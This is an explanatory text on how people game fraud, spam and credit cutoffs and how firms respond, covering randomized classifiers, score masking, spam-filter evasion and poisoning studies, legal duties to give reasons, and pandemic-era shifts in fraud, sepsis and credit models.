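Mixing models helps if it discourages mostly bad cases. It can harm only good cases that at least one of the models would reject as they stand. So the firm should look for models that are each accurate but that a fraudster has to fool in different ways.

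In one constructed case, a cluster of bad cases lies between two groups of good ones. Wherever the firm puts a single cutoff, all the bad cases can get past it, and the error rate is 0.61. Randomizing equally between two cutoffs lowers it to 0.5 through dilution. A coin toss would do as well, since good and bad cases are equally common here, so the example is more useful for showing the mechanism than for justifying the rule. In a second case, where bad cases surround the good ones, deterrence lowers the error rate from 0.43 to 0.34.

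Geary and Gouk then simulated gaming of decision trees on three real datasets. As they varied how hard gaming was, mixing two trees raised accuracy by up to 0.13 on card fraud, 0.08 on credit applications and 0.15 on house data. The gains appeared only when gaming was moderately hard. When it was very hard, nobody did it, and when it took almost no effort, everyone could fool both trees. At one difficulty level on the credit data, the mixture did slightly worse than the best single tree. Using more than two trees added little benefit.

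Another test compared choosing randomly between two trees with keeping a single tree hidden. People reported their outcomes to one another, and 5% of the reports were wrong. At first, the hidden tree did as well as the mixture or better, and much better on two of the datasets. On the card-fraud data, it lost that advantage within 100 shared reports. The mixture kept its advantage because even someone who knows both trees can't tell which one will decide the next case.

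This early success of secrecy seems to contradict Ghalme and colleagues, but the two firms behave differently. Geary and Gouk's firm chooses its hidden tree with people's likely guesses in mind, while Ghalme's lender assumes that people already know the rule. Secrecy seems to work best when a firm can predict what outsiders believe and those outsiders don't share their results. A fraud ring can collect 100 outcomes in an afternoon, which is more than a single loan applicant may ever see.

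All this theory assumes that people weigh costs and chances correctly and that the firm knows their costs. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) presents an earlier version of the approach that lets the attacker randomize too. On spam and malware, it gave a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than other hardened classifiers, even when attacks differed from what the designers had assumed.

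### Randomizing the features

A fraudster who fakes a feature wastes the effort if the model ignores it. Tan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, presented at a security conference in 2026, built a system called GAMER on this idea. Three of the authors work at Ant Group, a Chinese payment company. For each transaction, one of GAMER's two models sees only a random selection of features. The chance of using a feature is

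cost of faking it / extra profit from faking it when the model uses it

up to a maximum of 100%. At that chance, faking the feature brings in no more on average than it costs.

In the worked example, faking a feature costs $4. If the model uses the feature, faking it raises the fraudster's expected takings from $10.36 to $18.80, a gain of $8.44. The model should therefore use it just under half the time. This lowers the fraudster's average profit from $14.80 to a little over $11. Features that are expensive to fake stay in use more often. The platform that supplied the data found that fraudsters pay about $42 for a six-month-old account and $21 for a new one, so account age is fairly hard to fake.

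Ignoring features wastes information when nobody is faking them, so GAMER also runs an ordinary model on all the features. If the two models disagree by an unusual amount, the system assumes that someone has faked a feature and follows the model that uses a random selection of features. It doesn't do this when the ordinary model already predicts fraud, because a fraudster wouldn't fake features in order to get caught.

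On a public fraud dataset, an attack that sent up to 1,000 queries succeeded 97% of the time against an ordinary model and 28% of the time against GAMER. Without an attack, GAMER's F1 score was 0.80, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.83.

Tan and colleagues also used two months of real transactions from a large payment platform. In January 2023, fraudsters found flaws in the platform's detection system, and its rate of losses doubled. They report that GAMER raised F1 by 67.5% on average. That figure comes from daily results, so days when the ordinary model almost failed probably count heavily in it. Over the whole two months, F1 rose by about 25%, from 0.534 to 0.666, with the same type of model.

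After deployment, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20%, and attempted attacks fell by 10% to 20% a day. According to the paper, regulatory data confirm that attackers moved to other payment platforms. This is good evidence that fraudsters respond to costs, but it also means other firms' customers bore some of the fraud the platform avoided.

### Moving the cutoff

A firm that doesn't want to randomize each decision can change its cutoff from time to time, in addition to any scheduled recalibration. Whether this helps depends on how quickly fraudsters can find the new cutoff. Suppose the firm picks a new cutoff every Monday, and finding it takes ten trial payments, half of which fail at a cost of $50 each. The search costs $250 a week. Someone who sends two orders a week will probably skip it and place orders that are likely to pass wherever the cutoff is, but a ring that sends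 300 will pay for the search and then face a fixed, known cutoff for the rest of the week.

The firm also needs evidence for every cutoff it might use. If a limit of 950 lets too much fraud through, the firm breaks its promise in the weeks when it uses 950, even if the average over many weeks looks fine. Unpredictable moves also make monitoring harder, because when the share of blocked payments changes, staff have to work out how much of the change came from moving the cutoff. But a move can help confirm bunching.

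### Masking the scores

Another option is to leave the cutoff alone and give out misleading scores. Zoldi and Liu (2021) describe this in *Fraud Score Manipulation in Self-Defense of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Learning*, a patent for FICO, whose Falcon system scores card payments for banks. They assume that criminals train their own model to imitate Falcon and use it to pick frauds that will score just under a bank's cutoff.

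In their example, the cutoff is 950. The system randomly picks some payments that score 940 to 949 and swaps their scores with those of an equal number that score 0 to 9. It does the same with payments scoring 930 to 939 and 10 to 19, and so on toward the middle of the scale. Each score range keeps the same number of payments. Scores of 950 or more don't change, so the bank's block decisions stay the same.

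Zoldi and Liu built an imitation model from a million queries and used it to choose frauds with predicted scores between 930 and 950. A fraud succeeded if its real score was below 950.

| Payments swapped per range, relative to the number scoring 940 to 949 | Frauds that succeeded | Share of fraud dollars that got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Half | 71% | 66% |
| All | 65% | 60% |

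The vendor ran this test on its own product, so the results call for caution. Even with the most swapping, about two in three frauds got through. But the vendor gave the adversary a lot of help, including real card histories and knowledge of the most important data fields, and the patent calls the adversary's results "overly optimistic". Criminals with less information would succeed less often even without masking, and the test doesn't show how much further masking would reduce their success.

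More importantly, masking works only against someone who can see scores, such as an insider or a criminal posing as a merchant. A fraudster who sends payments sees only whether each one is approved or refused. Swaps below the cutoff don't change those decisions, so the fraudster would still find the cutoff with ten trial payments.

Swapping scores could also do damage in a firm with three bands, because scores below the block cutoff determine which payments people review. Some risky payments would be approved, and some safe ones would go to reviewers. To avoid this, the firm would have to keep the true scores for its own decisions, and the patent's flowchart does pass the original score to case management.

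The patent allows much stronger measures if the system detects signs of an attack, such as an abnormal volume of test queries or data that look artificial. The system can scramble scores over the whole range and send the bank a code that means it should ignore them. This would make probing nearly useless, but a false alarm could leave a bank without usable scores during a busy sale, when it needs them most.

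### Slow and vague answers

A firm can also make each answer less useful by delaying it. If each answer takes a day, a fraudster who halves the range with each payment needs ten days to find a cutoff among 1,000 points. A fraudster in a hurry can instead send 31 well-spaced payments on the first day, which narrow the cutoff down to about 32 points, and find it with 31 more on the second day. This faster search is easier to notice because it takes 62 payments instead of ten.

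Not every business can delay a rejection. An online shop can accept an order and cancel it before shipping, but a customer at a till needs an immediate answer. A platform that delays removing a post gives spammers less to learn from, but the post stays up longer.

Vague refusal messages do less harm. If every refusal carries the same message, a fraudster can't tell whether the score, a missing document or the cardholder's bank was the reason. But an honest customer can't tell either, and may have been able to fix the problem in a minute.

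### Like cases treated unlike

When the firm draws its cutoff from 850, 900 and 950 with equal probability, two honest customers can place identical orders that score 880, and the firm may approve one and block the other. Of the 60 honest customers who score between 850 and 900 each day, it blocks 20. Many people would find this unfair, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

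One counterargument is that a fixed rule isn't fair either. Geary and Gouk point out that a firm facing gaming must choose between a rule that people can game and a strict one that the firm knows will reject some good applicants, often those least able to game it. In the example, a fixed cutoff of 850 treats all 60 customers equally, but only by blocking them all. Any fixed cutoff also treats some nearly identical customers differently, such as those who score 899 and 900 when the cutoff is 900.

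This objection probably matters more when more is at stake. A blocked card payment is annoying, but the customer can usually pay another way. Losing a mortgage or an account to a random draw is much worse. A firm could also reduce the harm by sending cases that lose the draw to a reviewer instead of refusing them.

Randomizing also makes audits harder. An auditor who reruns the model on an old payment may get a different answer, and staff could pass off favouritism as chance. Geary and Gouk say that a firm may need audited or publicly verifiable randomness to show that it randomizes the way it announced. One way is to calculate each draw from the payment's number and a secret key, fix the key in advance, and let the auditor use it to repeat every draw.

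The random draws also help with audits. Under a fixed cutoff of 900, the firm never learns whether the orders it blocked were fraudulent. Under the equal draw, it approves a third of the orders scoring 900 to 949 and later learns their outcomes. By counting each of these orders as three, it can estimate the fraud rate for the whole range, much as Stripe did with the blocked payments it released at random.

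### Duties to give reasons

An explanation that helps an honest customer may also help a fraudster. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that EU data protection law entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan clearly qualifies, but a single blocked card payment may not.

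The firm doesn't have to disclose its formula. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If the cutoff is fixed, that is the information a prober wants, because being told "We would have approved $450" can replace several trial payments.

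Masked scores look especially hard to defend under this ruling. The credit assessor had given the customer information showing very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite. The court said that if the two results differed, the company had to explain the difference. A firm that gave people swapped scores would create the same kind of mismatch on purpose.

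A published random rule is easier to reconcile with transparency than a hidden cutoff. Geary and Gouk argue that the two are compatible because the firm hides only the next draw. But the firm would sometimes have to explain a decision by saying that the customer was unlucky.

Randomizing the cutoff would be awkward for lenders in the United States. Rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle rejected credit applicants to the specific main reasons, and saying that their score was too low isn't enough. If a random draw decided the case, a reason such as "too many recent credit applications" would be incomplete, because the same lender might have accepted an identical applicant. These rules generally don't cover a refusal to authorize a purchase at the point of sale, so card-fraud systems have more freedom than lenders.

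The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account. The platform must disclose whether it used automated means, the facts behind the decision, and the rule or law that the post broke, but it doesn't have to reveal a score or a cutoff. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers much of what spammers post. A platform therefore doesn't have to explain its decisions to many of the people most likely to probe for its cutoff, provided it identifies them correctly.

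EU data protection law has no such simple exception for trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business secret, but the court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A firm that considers its cutoff a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

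## Spam filtering from word probabilities to machine-learned ranking

Payment firms rarely publish their fraud data, but anyone with an inbox can collect spam, and the makers of several early spam filters published their code. Researchers could therefore attack real filters and count how many messages got through, and their results go back to the early 2000s. Since then, spammers have got past one kind of cutoff after another, and mail services have begun to judge the sender as well as the words of a message.

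### A cutoff of 99.9%

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described a filter that estimates the probability that a message is junk. It used 500 features, mostly words, plus some phrases such as "only $" and facts such as the hour of sending and the sender's domain type. The filter blocked a message only if this probability was above 99.9%, because most people would much rather see a junk message than lose a real one. If the probabilities are calibrated, this cutoff suits someone who considers losing a real message 999 times as bad as seeing a junk message in the inbox.

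Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their probabilities were very accurate, and their results suggest they were right. The percentages they report imply that 175 of their 251 test messages were junk. Using words alone, the filter blocked 170 messages, and five of those were legitimate, an error rate of 2.9%. Calibrated scores above 99.9% would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

This is probably because the filter was a naive Bayes model, which treats every word as separate evidence. If "free" and "money" nearly always appear together, the second word adds almost no information, but the model counts both in full. This pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

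When the researchers added the phrases and the facts about sending, the filter blocked 172 of the 175 junk messages and no legitimate ones. By the earlier formula for clean samples, 172 correct blocks show only that the error rate is at most 1.3%, at 90% confidence. The test was far too small to confirm a limit of 0.1%.

### Fifteen words

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a simpler filter, and the popular filter SpamBayes later built on its ideas. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and calculated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. To protect legitimate mail, he counted each appearance of a word in a legitimate message twice, so a word that appears 10 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail gets a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.67. He kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

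To score a new message, the filter uses the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It starts from even odds of spam and multiplies them by p / (1 − p) for each word, where p is that word's probability. The table shows the fifteen words from one real spam, a dubious business proposition.

| Words | Probability of spam | Each multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 | 99 |
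| enter, quality, investment, valuable | 0.82 to 0.91 | 4.7 to 9.8 |
| organization, very | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| standardization, sorry, supported, people's | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The seven suspicious words multiply the odds by about 2.2 billion, and the eight innocent ones divide them by about 237 million. That leaves odds of 9.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.903. Graham's filter blocks anything above 0.9, so it narrowly catches this message.

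Suppose the message also contains "describe", which appears in Graham's legitimate mail but in none of the 4,000 spams, and so has a probability of 0.01. It replaces "valuable", the least informative of the fifteen words, and divides the remaining odds of spam by 99. The score falls from 0.903 to 0.02.

Graham calls this spam atypical. In typical spam, all fifteen words have a probability of 0.99, and innocent words would have to replace eight of them to get the message through the filter. Seven would leave the score at 0.99, but eight would lower it to 0.01. Graham noticed that few messages score in between, so the exact cutoff hardly matters, and spam disguised this way wouldn't bunch just below it.

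The best protection in Graham's design was that each user would have a separate filter. One spam got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of one of his friends, but those words would be neutral in most people's filters. A spammer writing to a million people needs words that count as innocent in most of their filters.

The even starting odds are another weak point. Fawcett showed that the share of spam in an inbox can change greatly within a month.

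### Adding innocent words

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tested how well adding words to spam helps it evade SpamBayes. This filter classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those scoring above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure". They made 1,000 versions of a short advertisement for a spyware remover, which SpamBayes had scored 1.0, for each number of added words. The table gives the results for common English words.

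| Words added | Spam | Unsure | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The unsure band stopped nearly every message with 50 added words from passing as legitimate, but it barely helped at 100. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little, reducing the 943 to 735. Another filter, CRM114, let none of the versions through. Its typical score rose with the number of common words, possibly because it scored some word sequences as signs of spam.

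All of these versions came from a single spam, so the numbers could be very different for another message. Meyer's (2004) post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reports a rerun in which 781 of 1,000 versions got through with 100 added words. The original message in that test scored only 0.93, so it needed much less help to get below the cutoff.

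Lowd and Meek ran a much broader test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model (a form of logistic regression). Both were trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
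|---|---|---|---|
| Words common in public texts but rare in spam | 112 words | 149 words | None |
| First innocent words found by testing the filter | 59 words | 20 words | About 3,100 to 4,300 |
| Most innocent words found by testing the filter | 29 words | 9 words | About 62,000 to 69,000 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than the naive Bayes filter when nobody was attacking it. But it gave very large weights to some words that indicate legitimate mail, so a spammer who could test the filter needed to add fewer words to get a message past it. Better accuracy on ordinary mail therefore doesn't guarantee better resistance to attack.

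Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired against both filters, because so many spammers had already done it that such words had become a slight sign of spam.

Spammers gain more from testing a filter when more people share it. Lowd and Meek think it is reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Large mail services are therefore more attractive to test than Graham's personal filters.

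A spammer also needs to find out which test messages got through. John Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes sending 10,000 spams to one user, each with an image that the mail program would fetch from the sender's server if the message arrived. The test identified a small set of words that could get a spam through. Mail programs can prevent this feedback by not loading remote images.

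### Retraining, and mail that poisons it

Retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. They added innocent words to the spam in one set of messages, retrained both filters on that set, and tested them on other spam with words added from the same list. Before retraining, the added words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

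If spammers overuse a word that the filter associates with legitimate mail, retraining weakens that association. But the spammers in this experiment didn't look for new words after the filters changed. In practice, the defence works only if the mail service can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of such words.

Retraining also lets spammers influence the data a filter learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how spammers could use this to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. Once users or the filter label it as spam and SpamBayes retrains on it, those words raise the spam score of any message that contains them. If people lose enough real mail, they may turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

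With 10,000 training messages, about 100 attack messages (1%) were enough to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. But when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined, so a simple length check might have exposed them.

An attacker can also target a single message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. In a test with only 20 targets, an attacker who correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed SpamBayes's classification of it 60% of the time.

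They also tested two defences. The first trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter much worse at recognizing legitimate mail. It rejected every message in the dictionary attack and no ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because that attack harmed only a message that had not yet arrived.

The second defence resets both cutoffs using labelled mail. Nelson and colleagues hoped that the attack would raise the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so new cutoffs could still separate them. With the new cutoffs, SpamBayes labelled no legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail. The attack had probably also damaged the ranking, which changing the cutoffs cannot repair. Other ways of choosing the cutoffs might have done better.

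It is unclear how often spammers did this. Mason (2008) replied to the study in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, saying that he had not seen spammers use such attacks. A possible reason is that the attack messages sell nothing, and any benefit would also go to other spammers who write to the same people.

### Ignoring innocent words

A filter can also ignore innocent words when it scores a message. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a logistic regression with no negative word weights. The filter adds up the weights of the suspicious words in a message and flags it if the total reaches a fixed level. Legitimate mail helps to set that level during training, but adding innocent words to a message cannot lower its score.

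They compared this filter with an ordinary one on two public collections of email. They assumed that a spammer attacking the ordinary filter knew every weight and could choose the best words.

| | 2006 collection | 2007 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Words needed to get every spam past the ordinary filter | 7 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the ordinary filter without an attack | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of the non-negative filter without an attack | 82.6% | 93.6% |

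Spammers cannot get a message past the non-negative filter by adding words, but they can still remove or disguise the suspicious ones. The filter is also much less accurate than the ordinary one. On the 2007 collection, about one in 26 messages it flagged was legitimate, a rate few people would accept in their own inbox, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary filter.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest keeping both models and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. The payment system GAMER uses a similar arrangement, and both have the weakness that the operator has to recognize the attack.

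### Disguised text

Spammers disguise suspicious words by changing characters so that people can still read the word but a simple filter splits it into pieces, as in "v.ia.g.ra". They also hide meaningless formatting codes inside words. According to Fawcett, some filters removed the stray punctuation and codes before scanning the text, and counted them as additional evidence of spam. The disguise can then make a message more suspicious than the plain word would have, but someone has to write a rule for each new trick.

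Google's RETVec handles many such changes without separate rules. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a small model that turns each word into a list of 256 numbers. They trained it to give a word and its misspelled versions similar lists, so a spam filter using those lists treats all the versions as nearly the same word.

Google (2023) reports that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec raised its detection rate by 38% and lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%. Moving a cutoff can't improve both, so the new model must have ranked messages better.

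Google doesn't give the rates behind these percentages. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier caught at most 72% of the spam in the comparison, since the new classifier's rate can't exceed 100%. That would be far too low for Gmail as a whole, so this classifier was probably one of several defences.

### Judging the sender

Even the earliest filters used some information about the sender. Graham's filter treated server names and other technical details at the top of a message as words, and Graham expected spammers to find these harder to disguise than the text. But the basic email system lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, so an address's good record is of little use unless the mail service can check who is using it.

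Three standards now make this possible. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving service can check. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain the reader sees in the sender's address, and lets that domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

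Authentication lets a mail service build a record for each domain, including how much mail the domain sends and how often recipients report that mail as spam. Authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest, because spammers can authenticate domains too.

Those reports are imperfect labels. Lowd and Meek found that Hotmail's labels contained mistakes, since users sometimes clicked the wrong button, mislabelled mail on purpose or disagreed about what spam is. Partly for this reason, they allowed their filters a false positive rate as high as 10%. Wittel and Wu point out that wrong reports do more harm when a whole organization shares a filter.

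In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three authentication standards and to let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. Senders must also keep spam reports below 0.3% of their delivered mail. Google applies its bulk rules to domains that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail service in 2025.

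The 0.3% limit is a public, fixed cutoff, but it applies to a sender's record rather than a single message. A company that sends 100,000 messages stays below it if it gets fewer than 300 spam reports. The obvious way to adapt is to stop writing to people who don't want its mail, which helps everyone.

Spammers could instead split their mail among many domains to stay below 5,000 messages a day on each. Sending a million messages a day would then take more than 200 domains. They would have to pay for each one, and none would have a good record at first.

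### Ranking mail by many signals

A large mail service can feed each message's text, authentication results and sender history into learned models that rank messages by risk. Gmail combines such models with hand-written rules. When Google added new models built with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, it began blocking about 100 million more spam messages a day.

Combining signals makes it harder for a spammer to lower the score by changing only the text. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) measured this on automated Twitter accounts with three classifiers, one using the content of an account's tweets, one using the account's history, and one using both. The researchers then rewrote the bots' tweets to match human ones in their use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters.

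| Classifier | AUROC, original tweets | AUROC, all bot tweets rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.842 | 0.785 |
| Account history | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 |

The rewriting couldn't have changed the history score, because none of the score's inputs depend on the text. The more informative result is that history separated bots from people much better than content did, even beforehand. The test didn't include bot owners who fake a history or buy old accounts, as some payment fraudsters do.

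### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show that spam filters that rely on text are still easy to mislead. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six deep-learning filters on a collection that includes work email from employees of the energy company Enron. Without an attack, the filters were 97% to 99% accurate. The table shows the results of changing the words that most affected one filter's decisions.

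| Change to the key words | Accuracy of the six filters |
|---|---|
| None | 97% to 99% |
| Replace with synonyms | 94% to 97% |
| Insert random letters | 64% to 85% |
| Replace with a symbol the filters don't recognize | 55% to 89% |

The changes that hurt the filters most may also be the least useful to a spammer, since people can't understand a sales pitch whose main words are missing. Replacing words with synonyms keeps the message readable, but it hardly affected the filters, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym.

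Hotoğlu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The five filters they had trained from scratch were 32% to 46% accurate on these messages, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The sixth, which another team had trained on a large amount of general text, was 71% accurate.

The filters were trained on office email about twenty years older than the test messages, so both the spam and the legitimate messages were unfamiliar. These results therefore don't mean that GPT-3.5 is unusually good at disguising spam. They also can't show how filters would do against current language models, which are several generations newer.

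*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which a filter's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. It also cites evidence that training on altered messages raised one phishing detector's F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%.

Text-message filters have similar problems. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested filtering apps for Android and iOS on altered spam and found considerable weaknesses in all of them. Freely available models varied widely in how well they handled such changes. One that did better than the others on some changes was still vulnerable to look-alike and invisible characters, which Google had designed RETVec to withstand.

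Far less is known about how much spam gets past the large mail services. Google says that Gmail's defences together block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At that rate, a service that receives 10 billion such messages a day could deliver up to 10 million of them. Google does not say what share of legitimate mail Gmail blocks by mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how strict its cutoffs are.

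### Higher costs or sharper scores

Graham argued in 2002 that a filter could defeat spam by making it unprofitable, without catching every message. He put the response rate at no more than 15 responses per million messages. Suppose each response earns a spammer $20 and sending a million messages costs $30. If every message arrives, 15 responses bring in $300, and the filter has to block 90% of the messages to remove the profit. If domains, accounts and other expenses raise the cost to $150, blocking 50% is enough.

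In this calculation, doubling the cost of sending reduces the spammer's return as much as halving the share of spam that gets through. Large mail services have done both, but they haven't published figures that separate the two effects, so we can't say which did more to reduce spam.

The evidence suggests that text scores and domain reputation work best against different changes. RETVec shows that a better text score can still bring large gains against disguised words. But language models have made it very easy to write a new message for every recipient, which weakens any filter that looks for familiar wording. They don't make it cheaper to register 200 domains or easier to build a good record on each.

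Spammers can avoid those costs by taking over someone else's account. Their mail then passes authentication and benefits from the owner's good record, at least until people begin to report it. Before those reports arrive, the filter has to rely mainly on the text, the links and any sudden change in how the account sends mail.

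## What the 2020 pandemic did to fraud, credit and moderation systems

In the spring of 2020, honest people changed how they shopped, borrowed and paid within a few weeks. Unlike spammers, who change their mail to get past a filter, they had reasons unrelated to any model. Their new habits were a natural test of what happens to a cutoff when the cases change.

The pandemic is an imperfect test of cutoffs because lockdowns affected staff as well as cases. Where card issuers and hospitals left their cutoffs unchanged, shifts in the number of blocked payments and patient alerts came from changes in the payments and patients. YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home and let machines decide more cases without human review, so a jump in their removals partly reflects that choice. In lending, government relief altered the data behind credit scores, and lenders also approved applicants more selectively.

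### Card payments that no longer fit the pattern

Many fraud tools look for spending that is unusual for the cardholder. In 2020, Visa's *How fraud is shifting and how to respond* warned banks that almost all spending had become unusual, so false positives would inevitably spike. According to a trade news service it cites, the number of consumers buying groceries online instead of in a shop roughly quadrupled within eight weeks.

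In the running example, the machine blocks 0.1% of good payments. If unfamiliar but honest spending raised that to 0.5%, the machine would block 495 honest customers a day instead of 99, and the precision of the block band would fall from 86% to 55%. Precision also fell to 55% in the earlier example where fraud became rarer, but the machine didn't block more honest customers in that case.

Visa also expected the overall fraud rate to rise because more payments were online, where fraud is more common. Suppose 80% of a bank's payments are in shops, with 0.02% fraud, and 20% are online, with 0.2%. Its overall fraud rate is 0.056%. If the online share doubles to 40%, the rate rises to 0.092%, although neither kind of payment has become riskier. Travel bookings had been a large part of online payments and almost disappeared, so Visa advised banks to remove them from older figures before comparing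 those figures with newer ones.

Fraud labels probably became less accurate too. Visa mentions reports that US cardholders were disputing transactions at two to three times the previous rate, and it expected some customers to dispute genuine purchases because they were short of money or regretted buying. A bank that counted every dispute as fraud could have tightened a cutoff that was already blocking too many honest people.

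The paper comes from Visa's consulting arm, which sells help with these problems, and it gives no measured false positive rates. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is unknown.

Tech Brew reports that new spending patterns set off fraud alerts at American Express, and that staff wrote manual overrides for types of transaction that the existing model would probably have flagged. Such an override works like a looser cutoff for one type of payment. It spares honest customers false alerts, but it also helps any fraudster who sends that type of payment.

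The company had a replacement model almost ready in February 2020, but many of the model's assumptions about spending no longer made sense, so the team decided to rework it instead of launching it.

### Sepsis alerts at an unchanged cutoff

Researchers at several US hospitals published counts from before and after the lockdowns, which neither Visa nor American Express did. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) covers a widely used model that scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers used the same alert cutoff, a score of 6, throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

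| Week, relative to the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if hospitals had only lost patients who would never have set off an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, for 14% of patients. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in who was in hospital or how ill they were.

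One week after the first case, the number of alerts had fallen slightly, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have noticed the change later than one that also tracked this share.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital. Many hospitals had also designed their response to alerts with bacterial sepsis in mind, and that response may not suit a patient with Covid-19.

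### What UK banks reported

Evidence from banks is broader but much less precise. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). According to the paper, the likely cause was that unemployment and paused mortgage payments had changed so much that models needed recalibrating.

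The survey covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). So 35% is about nine banks. They could describe the effect only as small or large, and the Bank warns that the answers don't show how severe it was. The question covered every use of machine learning, from marketing to detecting money laundering, so there is no separate figure for credit or fraud.

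A bank's answer may also have depended on how closely it monitored its models. In August 2020, relief was still keeping many borrowers from defaulting, so a bank could not yet know how well its credit model had ranked them.

UK banks stopped using a credit cutoff for Bounce Back Loans. Small firms could get these loans without any assessment of their creditworthiness, and the government guaranteed 100% of each one. Bholat and colleagues report that banks later used machine learning to find the riskier loans within some portfolios.

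### How payment relief raised credit scores

The effect of relief on credit scores is best documented in the United States. A high credit score means low risk, the reverse of the fraud scores described so far. In the Federal Reserve studies cited here, a subprime borrower is one with a score below 620.

In March 2020, the CARES Act let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year without penalty, and automatically paused most federal student loans. A missed payment normally lowers a borrower's credit score, but the law generally required lenders to report paused accounts as "current", so someone who had stopped paying could look the same as someone who had kept up. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, conclude that these pauses largely drove the unusual rise in scores that year and probably made recent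 payment history a less reliable sign of risk.

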